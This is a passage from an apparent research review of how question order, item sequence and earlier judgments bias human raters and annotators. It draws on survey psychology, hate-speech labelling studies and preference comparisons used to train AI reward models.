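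Rating forms could produce the same illusion. Suppose a form asks about accuracy and then about overall quality, and raters base the second answer on the first. The developer would find a strong correlation between the two answers and might conclude that accuracy matters more to raters than it does. A form that asked about tone first could make tone look just as important.

### Avoiding repetition

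The rules of ordinary conversation can instead lead people to leave out of a later answer what they have already said in an earlier one. Strack and Schwarz give the example of a man who has just answered the question "How is your wife?" and then hears "And how is your family?" He will probably talk about the children, because he has already reported on his wife. If the question about his family had come first, his answer would have included her.

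In 1988 Strack, Martin and Schwarz tested whether people follow this rule in questionnaires. They asked people how happy they were with their dating and then with life as a whole. When nothing connected the questions, the answers correlated at 0.55. When an introduction announced two questions about the respondent's life, the correlation was 0.16 according to Strack and Schwarz, although a later paper by the same group puts it at 0.26. People had just thought about their dating in both versions, but they apparently left it out of the second answer when the questions seemed to belong together.

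The later paper, *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* by Schwarz, Strack and Mai, repeats the test with German adults and their relationships. The correlation between satisfaction with the relationship and with life was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when it came second. With a joint introduction to the two questions, it fell to 0.18. In two further versions, the researchers explicitly told people either to include the relationship in the general answer or to leave it out. The results for including it closely matched those without the introduction, and the results for leaving it out closely matched those with it. This is good evidence that people had been following an unstated rule.

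The number of specific questions also matters. Schwarz and colleagues found that after several of them, people treated the general question as a request for a summary and included what they had already reported. On a rating form, one specific question before the overall score could therefore affect that score differently than five would. The rule may also vary between raters from different countries. Stark and colleagues cite an argument that people in collectivist cultures pay more attention to what the questioner wants to know.

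People who are trying not to repeat themselves can give different answers even to nearly identical questions. Strack, Schwarz and Wänke asked people how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The correlation between the answers was 0.96 when the questions appeared in what looked like two unrelated surveys, but 0.65 when both appeared in one box under a shared introduction. A developer who checks a rater's reliability by asking the same question in slightly different words could therefore mistake the rater's effort to be informative for carelessness.

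### The inclusion/exclusion model

Conversational rules are one reason people leave information out of a judgment. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, fit these rules into a broader theory, the inclusion/exclusion model. In this model, people judge something by forming a mental picture of it and comparing that picture with a standard. *Mental Construal Processes* explains that the same information produces assimilation if people include it in the picture and contrast if they use it to form the standard.

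Schwarz and Bless tested this by reminding some German students of politicians involved in a scandal. These students then trusted politicians in general less, but trusted specific other politicians more. The disgraced politicians belong to the category "politicians", so thinking of them lowered its rating. When students rated another individual politician, they compared that person with the disgraced ones, which made the person look more honest. By the same logic, a dangerous medical answer could lower a rater's opinion of the chatbot as a whole while making the next answer look better.

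The spacing between questions can also determine which effect occurs. In a study by Ottati and colleagues, people answered a question about free speech for a group they liked, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, or disliked, such as the American Nazi Party, and later one about free speech in general. Asking about a liked group raised support for free speech in general when other questions separated the two, but lowered it when the general question came immediately afterwards. A developer who spreads out related items might therefore reverse an order effect without removing it.

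### A norm that the second question brings to mind

In the evenhandedness experiments, a second question about a rival group reminds people that the two sides deserve equal treatment. Smith's data on national service show a similar pattern. Among people who opposed national service for women, 39 percent supported it for men when the question about men came first, and 28 percent when it came second. Almost everyone who favoured service for women also favoured it for men, in either order. This fits a norm of equal treatment, although question order may also have affected who opposed service for women.

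The norm could affect the answer at either of the last two steps. Some people may sincerely decide that equal treatment is right, while others keep their original view and change only what they report. Smith thought these two cases would be hard to tell apart. The difference matters because a sincere change can last. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that an earlier question can lead people to apply a norm they hadn't realized was relevant, and they count this as a real change of attitude.

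Following a norm of evenhandedness also differs from simply repeating earlier answers. A rater who repeats answers might give two recipes the same rating, but evenhandedness should matter only for pairs like two requests for campaign speeches from rival parties.

### The wish to be consistent

People may also adjust an answer because contradicting themselves is uncomfortable or embarrassing. In 1960 McGuire found that asking people about logically related beliefs led them to make those beliefs more consistent, which he called the Socratic effect. He had expected this to take days or weeks, but later researchers found that much of it happened within the first session. The effect also depended on people noticing how the questions were connected.

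Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest how to distinguish consistency pressure from the effect of beliefs that an earlier question brought to mind. Consistency pressure must depend on how the person answered the earlier question, not only on its topic. It should also be stronger when related questions are together, because people can then see the connection. Beliefs brought to mind sometimes have more influence when the questions are scattered, because people are less likely to notice and discount them.

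A related idea is commitment, the tendency of people to act in line with a position they have taken or something they have done. In a 1966 experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked women in California to let a team of five or six men spend two hours listing the products in their homes. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap for the same organisation three days earlier, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who had received no earlier request. The first request may have changed how the women saw themselves, but it could also have made the organisation more familiar or harder to refuse. A user who has approved several small edits by a coding agent is in a comparable position when the agent proposes a large one.

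Cognitive dissonance theory offers another explanation. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which people reduce by changing one of them. Someone who chooses between two good options gives up the advantages of the other, and can ease the discomfort by deciding that the chosen option was better all along. If raters do this, an earlier choice changes what they prefer as well as how they answer next.

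### Does choosing change what people prefer?

Jack Brehm tested this prediction in 1956. He asked 225 women to rate eight household products, let each choose one of two products to keep, and asked for new ratings. On average, the chosen product's rating rose and the rejected one's fell. This effect, known as the spreading of alternatives, was larger when the two products had started with similar ratings. Brehm argued that closer decisions cause more dissonance. Psychologists used variations of his design for the next half-century.

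In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that this design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone in a group rates two mugs a 5. Ratings are imprecise, and half the group actually likes the blue mug at 5.5 and the red one at 4.5, while the other half has the opposite preference. Everyone then chooses the mug they really like more. When they rate the mugs again, the chosen mug averages 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. The ratings now differ by one point, although everyone likes each mug as much as before.

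The choice gave the experimenter information that the first ratings had missed. Imprecise ratings can therefore also explain why Brehm found more spreading in close decisions, a pattern that seemed to support dissonance theory. If someone rates one mug 8 and the other 2, their choice is predictable, but if they rate the mugs equally, their choice reveals which one they really prefer.

Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. The choice cannot have affected either rating, so any spreading in this group must come from the design. They found significant spreading there. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in 2015 that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof needs further assumptions, but agreed that the design flaw was real. A researcher can estimate the true effect of choosing by subtracting the spreading in the control group from the spreading among people who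 chose after the first rating and before the second.

Another solution is to make the choice uninformative. In 2010 Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told people they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see. No destinations had appeared, so the choice could not reveal an existing preference. People still rated their supposed choices higher afterwards, but not when a computer had chosen for them. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people receive false feedback about what they chose, take a similar approach.

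The evidence now favours a real but moderate effect. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that had controlled for the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of Brehm's followers had therefore measured something real, but the artefact inflated their results. Most of this research concerns things people might want for themselves, like snacks and holidays. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's tax question has less reason to regret the rejected one, so the effect could be smaller.

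It is less clear whether people must remember a choice for it to change their preferences. In 2001 Lieberman and colleagues found as much spreading in patients with amnesia as in other people, but they used the older design. In 2014 Salti and colleagues controlled for the artefact and found a change only for choices that people remembered. In 2012 Sharot and colleagues reported that they could still detect the effect two and a half to three years after the choice.

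Chen and Risen's argument also applies to feedback data. If a rater prefers concise responses on Monday and again on Tuesday, Monday's choices may have strengthened the preference, or the rater may already have had it. A correlation between earlier and later choices is consistent with both explanations, so to tell them apart a developer needs some variation that does not depend on the rater's taste, such as a random order of items.

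### What each account predicts for a rater

The table applies these accounts to a rater who judges one AI response after another. Most entries are inferences from experiments on surveys and consumer choices, not measurements of raters.

| Cause | Assimilation or contrast? | Does delay weaken it? | Does hiding earlier answers weaken it? | Strongest on close calls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations brought to mind | Usually assimilation; contrast if the rater notices and overcorrects | Yes | Little, because the rater has already thought of them | Yes, if the rater sees reasons on both sides |
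| Earlier answer reused as evidence | Assimilation | Yes, as the rater forgets the answer | Yes, unless the rater remembers it | Yes, if the new item offers little to go on |
| Avoiding repetition | Contrast, or a weaker link between answers | Yes, and assimilation may replace it | Little, because the rater still assumes the developer has the answer | No, strongest when questions overlap |
| Earlier item used as a standard | Contrast | Yes, as newer items replace it | Little, because the rater has still seen the item | Not especially; strongest after an extreme item |
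| Norm of evenhandedness | Towards equal treatment | Yes, if the rater forgets the parallel case | Partly | No, strongest when the rater favours one party |
| Wish to look consistent | Assimilation | Yes | Yes, especially if reviewers cannot see them either | Yes, because a small change is easy to justify |
| Preference changed by choosing | Assimilation | Little | Little if the change has already happened | Yes |

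Several of these predictions conflict, so developers could test them, for example by letting a random half of the raters see their earlier answers. If carryover is much weaker among those who can't see them, raters were probably reusing their answers or trying to look consistent. If it is about the same in both groups, the earlier items probably influenced what came to mind or what standard the raters used. The test works best when raters have judged too many items to remember each answer.

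Another test is to have some raters read the first response without judging it. Reading alone can bring considerations to mind or set a standard, but it gives the rater no answer to reuse or defend. If raters who judged the response showed more carryover than those who only read it, that would suggest that answering itself has an effect. This would also address Smith's question about whether stating an opinion has more effect than just thinking about the topic. However, raters who only read may pay less attention, so they would need a task that requires equal care, such as counting the factual claims.

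Varying the distance between related questions can help show whether raters are trying to look consistent or avoid repeating themselves. If they want to look consistent, their answers should be most alike when the questions are adjacent. If they are avoiding repetition, adjacent answers should differ more. A longer delay, such as a week, should remove most effects of what was recently on the rater's mind, but not a change in preference caused by making the earlier choice.

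Finding the most carryover on close calls would do much less to identify the cause, because four of the seven accounts predict it. The Bradley-Terry model also implies it for any influence that shifts the difference between two responses' scores by a constant amount. Suppose an earlier answer adds 0.5 to that difference. If the responses were otherwise equal, the chance of choosing the favoured one rises from 50 to 62 percent. If it was already ahead by 3, the chance rises only from 95 to 97 percent. To learn whether earlier answers influence close calls more strongly, a researcher would have to compare the shifts in scores rather than in percentages.

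## Does the order of items change raters' labels?

Survey respondents usually answer many different questions once each, but a rater often answers the same one or two questions about dozens or hundreds of items. Much of the evidence on item order comes from survey researchers and computer scientists who paid people to label tweets as hate speech or offensive language.

### The layout of the form

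In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) had 1,007 online workers label the same 20 tweets. Some chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. Others first answered whether the tweet contained hate speech and, if they said no, whether it contained offensive language. The rest began with offensive language and went on to hate speech only if they said yes.

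In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), workers labeled 41.3 percent of tweets as hate speech when they had a single screen, 46.6 percent when the hate speech question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second. The shares for offensive language, in the same order, were 40.0, 35.4 and 33.8 percent. Tweets with neither label made up 18 or 19 percent of the total in the first two versions, but 27 percent when the offensive language question came first.

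The labels may have differed because workers wanted to avoid a second question, rather than because of question order itself. Workers could finish a tweet after one question by answering yes when hate speech came first, or no when offensive language came first. Both answers were more common in those versions than on the single screen. Survey respondents also sometimes give false answers to shorten a task, which Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, calls "motivated misreporting".

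Kern and colleagues avoided this problem in a larger experiment in which raters labelled every tweet for both hate speech and offensive language. They recruited 917 Americans, randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and gave each person up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
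| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Splitting the labels across screens usually mattered more than their order. Raters marked about 7 percentage points more of the tweets as offensive when each tweet had two screens instead of one, perhaps because it is easier to leave a box unticked than to answer no to a direct question. With two screens per tweet, raters used the hate speech label 1.4 percentage points less often when it came second, but order made almost no difference to their use of the offensive language label.

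Order mattered more when raters finished one label for all their tweets before starting the other. The share of tweets labeled offensive was 4.6 points lower when that label came second, and the share labeled hate speech was 1.7 points lower. But by the second label, these raters had already read all their tweets once, so they may have been tired, or the tweets may have seemed less shocking.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each layout. They tested the models on 750 new tweets with labels from all five layouts. They averaged each model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. This average ranged from 77 to 80 percent for offensive language and from 68 to 70 percent for hate speech. The models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. However, matching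 the rate of a label does little to raise this average, so a model could have learned to call more tweets offensive without scoring higher on labels from its own layout.

Kern and colleagues also compared the models' individual predictions, which are more revealing, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For offensive language, the four models trained on split-screen labels agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the one-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. Using two screens instead of one therefore seems to have affected the trained models' predictions, while question order had little effect. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these figures may not apply to today's reward models.

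### Labels over the course of a session

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to test whether labels changed as each rater worked through a batch of 50 tweets. Across 44,550 annotations by 908 raters, the last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language.

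The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label, and none showed a significant increase. It was steepest for offensive language, at nearly 7 points over the batch, when each tweet had two screens and the offensive language question came first. When raters labelled all the tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language, neither label declined significantly. Beck and colleagues couldn't explain this pattern by contrast or assimilation. Because every layout had the same number of tweets, they suggested that raters became tired or bored.

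Their data can't confirm this explanation, because all 15 raters of a batch saw its tweets in the same order. Suppose the fortieth tweet in a batch gets few hate speech labels. The raters may have been tired by then, or they may have just read several worse tweets that made this one look mild. The data can't show which, because every rater judged it after the same 39 tweets. If each rater had seen a different order, the researchers could have looked for fatigue by comparing labels for the same tweet early and late in the session. They could also have looked for contrast by comparing its labels after mild and after hateful tweets, at the same point in the session.

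The fixed order also makes the decline less certain. The published standard errors treat all the annotations as independent, but there are only 60 different tweets at each position, and those near the end may happen to be milder. If the share of raters who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of 25 points across tweets, chance differences between tweets would typically produce a gap of about 1.5 points between the first position and the last. The 2.8-point decline in hate speech labels is less than twice that, so it could be due to chance. The decline in offensive language labels is less likely to be.

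*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that labels changed little over a session. Two annotators labelled examples of antithesis from research papers, shown in random order, and could label them "annoying". One annotator used this label at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other used it more in the second of two batches, done on different days (10.0 percent of items from 2026 papers, up from 5.6 percent), but at a steady rate within each batch. Each annotator also judged 80 items twice. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, and the other changed two to it and none from it. Two people are too few to rule out a drift of a few percentage points, but the jump between days suggests that a break can affect labels as much as a long session.

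Labels can also become less reliable without shifting in one direction. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches.

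Abdulmumin and colleagues consider the longer runs of the same label a sign that two of the students were labelling without thinking. But a random sequence with the dataset's overall mix of labels would have runs averaging about 1.6 tweets, so a modest change in the mix could also explain the increase. Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still stable. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having labelled many tweets from the effect of a busy term.

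### The influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a label depends on the one just before it. They reanalysed several datasets that online workers had labelled, using the model

Y_t = β0 + β1·Y_(t−1) + β2·Gold + error.

Here Y_t is the worker's label for the current item, Y_(t−1) is their label for the previous item, and Gold is the correct label according to experts. If workers judge each item on its own merits, the previous label doesn't help predict the current one once the correct label is known, and β1 is zero. Labels move towards the previous one if β1 is positive and away from it if β1 is negative. For tasks with two possible answers, Mathur and colleagues used the logistic version of this model, so β1 measures a change in log-odds.

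The table shows the results for workers who passed a check on the quality of their work.

| Task | Answer | β1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | Yes or no | −0.17 |
| Which of two events happened first? | One of two | −0.57 |
| How much emotion does a headline express? | Mostly a 0–100 scale | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Does a translation keep the meaning? | 0–100 slider | +0.03 |

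In both two-answer tasks, workers tended to switch labels from one item to the next. In the sentence task, if an item was otherwise a toss-up, workers were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose a label if they had just used it than if they had just used the other one. In the event task, they were about 14 points less likely. The difference would be smaller on easier items. Neither effect was significant when Mathur and colleagues included all workers, some of whom had given every item the same label.

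Contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end, could explain the switching. A worker who expects about half the answers to be yes may feel after three yeses that a no is overdue. Both explanations predict a negative β1, so these data can't distinguish between them. The headline task may show no effect because workers rated six other qualities of a headline between two ratings of the same emotion, but the small dataset may also be a reason.

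Translation scores moved slightly towards the previous score. When a worker's previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next was 0.03 standard deviations higher on average. This influence shrank over a set of 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still learning to use the slider at the start. Fatigue would more plausibly have made the influence grow. The influence was much larger, at 0.19, and did not fade among workers whose scores the original researchers had rejected as unreliable.

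Averaging scores from more workers reduced the bias but did not remove it. When one worker scored each translation, scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. The difference was still 0.12 when 15 workers' scores were averaged, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues expected this to do little harm to rankings of whole translation systems, since each system's translations followed both good and bad ones. But the scores of individual translations were still biased, and a developer would use those scores to train a model.

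### Expert decisions in sequence

Mathur and colleagues left open whether experts are affected too. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), found that three groups of professionals had the same tendency to switch. American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one, and the order of cases changed about 2 percent of their decisions. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike, even among pitches in the same place. This effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

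In the experiment with loan officers in India, the tendency to switch reversed up to 9 percent of decisions among officers who approved a moderate share of loans and whose pay did not depend on accuracy. Chen and colleagues generally found more switching among less experienced people, after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate. Labelling often combines several of these conditions, since many raters work quickly through similar items and earn the same whether or not a particular label is right.

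Chen and colleagues consider the gambler's fallacy the best explanation. Quotas, learning and a wish to treat everyone fairly fit the evidence less well, but the researchers couldn't completely rule out contrast effects.

The professionals' decisions were more like the answers in the two-answer tasks, where workers also tended to switch, than like the translation scores. This may be because a slider encourages people to start from their last score and adjust it, while a series of yes-or-no answers makes streaks easy to notice. That is a guess, because the tasks also differed in difficulty, length and subject.

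### After a series of extreme items

When items are in random order, most of them follow an ordinary item. A series of extreme items can have a much larger effect on the labels that come after it. In their experiment with 20 tweets, Eckman and colleagues showed some workers the less hateful tweets first and others the more hateful ones first, and compared how the two groups labeled the tweets in the middle. Workers called these tweets hate speech 51 percent of the time after the milder tweets and 33 percent after the worse ones. Beck calls this initial evidence of a contrast effect. The 18-percentage-point difference is the largest in this group of studies, but it comes from a handful of tweets.

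Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, interviewed two annotators who had scored the same 250 texts twice, several months apart, from 0 for objective to 100 for subjective. One suspected that after several subjective texts in a row they had begun to look for signs of objectivity, and so had scored the next texts as more objective. This is one person's impression, not a test. The correlation between first and second scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other, but annotators had strongly disagreed on most of these texts the first time, so unstable scores were likely even without an order effect.

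A larger experiment found contrast in judgments of people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) asked 570 Americans to rate job applicants. Everyone saw the same twelve applicants, with photographs of real people, mixed with eight others. Depending on the group, those eight had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. People who saw the AI-generated faces would have interviewed 72.5 percent of the twelve shared applicants, compared with 77.4 percent for people who saw only ordinary photographs. They also rated these applicants about 0.15 points lower on a seven-point scale of suitability for hiring. The retouched photographs had no such effect.

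Before collecting the main data, Alvero and colleagues planned two exploratory tests of how this carryover worked. They tested whether ratings dropped further when a real applicant came immediately after an AI-generated face, and whether ratings dropped further with each additional AI-generated face. Neither effect was significant.

The null result for the immediately preceding face is fairly informative. Hiring ratings were, if anything, 0.08 points higher immediately after a face, and the margin of error excludes an extra drop of more than about 0.05 points. The result for the number of faces is much weaker evidence, because the estimated drop of 0.017 points per face would add up to 0.14 points over eight faces, nearly the whole effect. Everyone had also seen two of the eight faces before the first of the twelve real applicants, so their standards may have shifted before the researchers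 could measure a gradual change.

Seeing the AI-generated faces therefore affected later ratings, but apparently not only through the face just before. A developer who checks only whether each label depends on the previous one, as Mathur and colleagues did, could miss a change in standards that affects the whole session.

### When earlier items are useful context

Sometimes raters should take earlier items into account. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues recorded 28 people talking about subjects such as their greatest accomplishment, and divided the recordings into 2,574 short clips. Online workers rated how positive and how excited the speaker sounded in each clip. Some workers heard clips from all the speakers in random order, while others heard each answer's clips in their original order.

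Workers who heard the clips in sequence rated the speakers as slightly more positive, at 5.37 on average compared with 5.26. Their ratings were also closer to how the speakers said they had felt. In recordings made outside the exam period, the average gap between workers' and speakers' ratings fell from 1.20 to 1.12 for positivity and from 1.82 to 1.67 for excitement.

This suggests that the earlier clips helped workers understand the speaker. But the speakers rated their emotions once per answer, not once per clip, so workers who had heard more of the answer could match that rating more easily. Workers who heard the clips in order also agreed with one another less than those who heard them in random order. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that context affected different workers in different ways.

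Labels that depend on context can be harder for a model to learn if it doesn't have the same context. When Jaiswal and colleagues trained models on single clips, the average error for positivity was 1.20 with labels from workers who had heard the clips in sequence and 1.13 with labels from workers who had heard them in random order. Adding four earlier clips as input reduced the error for excitement by 10.5 percent for labels made in sequence and by 4.4 percent for labels made in random order. It reduced the error for positivity by about 8 percent for both. These are small models from 2019, but a mismatch between what the rater saw and what the model receives could still make labels harder to learn.

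Whether an earlier item's influence is a bias depends on what the label is for. A rater needs to read the earlier turns of a conversation to judge a chatbot's fifth reply properly, but another user's conversation that the rater saw just before is irrelevant. A less clear case is a rater who is annoyed by a mistake in the second turn and marks down a good fifth reply. The lower score is reasonable if the developer wants to rate the whole conversation, but misleading if the score is meant to describe only that reply.

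### Typical size and direction

When items appear in random order, their order typically changes yes-or-no labels by a few percentage points, and sometimes by no detectable amount. The 14-point effect in the event task is an exception, and it applies to items that could go either way. Raters may use a label such as "offensive" slightly less as a session goes on, but the evidence comes mainly from one dataset. When raters choose between two answers, they tend to switch from the one they just gave, while slider scores can move slightly toward the previous score. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction to every task.

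The 18-point difference after mild and hateful tweets shows what can happen when the order is not random. Developers sometimes create such an order themselves, for example through active learning, which selects the items people label next, usually those likely to improve the model most. Beck and colleagues warn that this selection ignores how the order affects raters. A moderation queue that puts the worst posts first could have a similar problem, because borderline posts would always come after extreme ones.

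## How do earlier answers affect preference comparisons?

Carryover can affect a preference comparison in more ways than it can affect a single label. The rater reads one response before the other, may have just scored both, and may have chosen the response used in the previous turn of the same conversation. Researchers have measured the effect of position within a pair fairly well but have only indirect evidence about the other two effects.

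### Which response comes first

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested the effect of response order using 100 exchanges from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each exchange had two responses. The raters, 94 American online workers, read the responses as text or heard them as synthetic speech, one after the other, in an order that varied between raters. Each rater judged 20 pairs, scoring each response on a slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) and then choosing one response or a tie.

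In speech, a response scored 2.61 points lower when it came first than when it came second, with a margin of error from 0.58 to 4.65. The estimate for text was half a point larger, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The order effect is small compared with the score gap when raters declared a winner, which was typically 20 points in speech and 34 in text. Based on a rough calculation from the large variation in scores between raters, the second response would score higher in about 54 of 100 evenly matched pairs.

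In smaller follow-ups with 15 to 23 raters each, raters also tended to favour the second response when it was read in three other voices. The estimate was in the opposite direction when raters heard the earlier conversation in two different voices, but none of these groups was large enough to support a firm conclusion.

With this layout, a position effect is also a form of carryover, because the rater judges the second response with the first in mind. The second may benefit from being fresher in memory, or raters may score the first cautiously because they don't know what the second will be like. Raters could go back and change a score, and in 23 percent of the speech trials they replayed the first clip after hearing the second.

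Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in scores over the 20 trials, even though raters sped up. For speech, the margin of error excludes a rise or fall of more than about 3.5 points between the first trial and the last. For text, scores rose by an estimated 3 points, which could be chance. This null result is useful evidence about fatigue, but it doesn't rule out one pair influencing the next. The pairs came in random order, so a rater who was generous after a bad pair and harsh after a good one could still have a steady average. Testing for this would mean comparing each score with the previous ones, as Mathur and colleagues did with labels.

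An older dataset has a position difference of similar size. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes about 9,000 comparisons collected for NVIDIA. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6 percent of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5 percent, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, Response 2 won 53 percent of the time, the same share as in the example Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk used to show how a small shared error affects a reward model. Slight preferences accounted for 3.7 points of the 5.1-percentage-point gap.

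Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have preferred Response 2 more often because they read it last, or because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Randomly swapping the responses would have distinguished between these explanations. In separate helpfulness ratings, annotators also scored Response 2 higher in 39.3 percent of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9 percent, but both explanations predict this.

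*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) reports a more reassuring result. Annotators in India compared responses from 30 models in ten languages, with three people judging each pair. When the researchers repeated 10 percent of the pairs with the responses in the opposite order, the verdict stayed the same more than 90 percent of the time.

That test could easily miss an effect as small as the one in HelpSteer2. Suppose annotators pick whichever response comes second in 5 percent of pairs and ignore position in the rest. The second response would win 5 percentage points more often than the first, but switching the responses would change only 5 percent of the verdicts. The full set of comparisons provides stronger evidence. Every model appeared equally often in each position, and Watts and colleagues found no particular preference for either position.

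People sometimes favour the first option. In August 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began listing equally rated answers in random order instead of by age. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) uses this change to estimate that users were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when its position was random. The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers, perhaps because many readers stopped before the end of the list. A rater who has to finish both responses can't stop early, which may be why the first response had no such advantage in the experiment with text and speech.

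Position seems to matter most when the options are hard to tell apart. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picked the image most like a reference image, and they favoured images placed near the reference on the page. This bias was strongest in the phase where the options were often very similar. It also reduced accuracy on test questions that had a correct answer because one of the options was the reference image itself.

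### Several comparisons from one ranking

When a developer turns a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the pairs cannot contradict one another. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the dataset will contain a preference for A over C, even if the rater never compared those two directly.

Suppose a rater has no preference among four responses and tosses a coin for each of the six pairs. There are 64 possible sets of answers, and 40 of them contain a contradiction, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the same rater instead ranks the four responses in a random order, the ranking can't contain a contradiction. Because the ranking format guarantees consistency, that consistency is not evidence that raters have firm preferences.

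Ranking several responses together also links the errors in the resulting comparisons. A rater who misreads the worst of nine responses and ranks it first gets eight of the 36 pairs wrong. Even in a random ranking, knowing that A beat B raises the chance that A also beat C from one half to two thirds. A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores for all the responses would leave that chance at one half.

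Pairs drawn from the same ranking would be related even if earlier judgments did not influence raters. Carryover could strengthen that relationship, for example if raters judge every response against the first one they read, or place a sixth response without reconsidering the order of the first five. Ouyang and colleagues found overfitting, which shows that the pairs were strongly related but not whether raters would have judged them differently one at a time. A developer could test this by having some raters rank the responses and others judge the same pairs on separate days. The contradictions in the second group's judgments would show how much consistency the ranking format had imposed.

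### Scores given just before the choice

On many rating forms, annotators score each response before choosing between them. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored both responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The correlation between their preferences and the differences in helpfulness scores was 0.90.

Preferences may agree with earlier ratings because of carryover. A rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 already has an answer, and would look inconsistent choosing the lower-rated one. But ratings and preferences should agree closely anyway, because they concern the same two responses. Carryover would make them agree more closely when raters score first than when they choose first, and neither HelpSteer2 nor the experiment with text and speech had a group that chose first.

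Wang and colleagues point out that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. This may be only weak evidence that raters did more than copy their scores. The form had no "equally good" option, so raters who scored two responses equally still had to choose one, and the way the researchers combined the answers could have produced much of this consistency by chance.

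Each task had three to five annotators, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. Suppose every annotator picked a side at random and rated it "slightly better." With three annotators, all three would agree 25 percent of the time, and any other result would round to a tie. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5 percent of the time. With five, at least three would always agree. The 45.5 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of a real preference beyond the scores.

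Training results provide better evidence that annotators did not simply copy their preferences from their scores. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that preferences calculated from the scores were less useful for training Bradley-Terry models than the annotators' own choices. Those choices therefore probably contained some information that the scores did not, though the scores may still have influenced many of them.

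A developer could measure how scoring responses affects the later choice between them by randomly assigning half of the raters to choose before they score. If raters who score first choose the higher-scored response more often, the question order is causing some of the agreement between scores and choices. The developer would also need to compare the two groups' scores, because raters who choose first may adjust their scores to fit the choice.

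### Values stated before the comparisons

Before PRISM participants talked to any model, they completed a survey in which they rated how important it was to them that an AI's responses were factual, creative, safe and so on. Someone who has just said that factual answers matter most may feel bound to score them highly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 responses.

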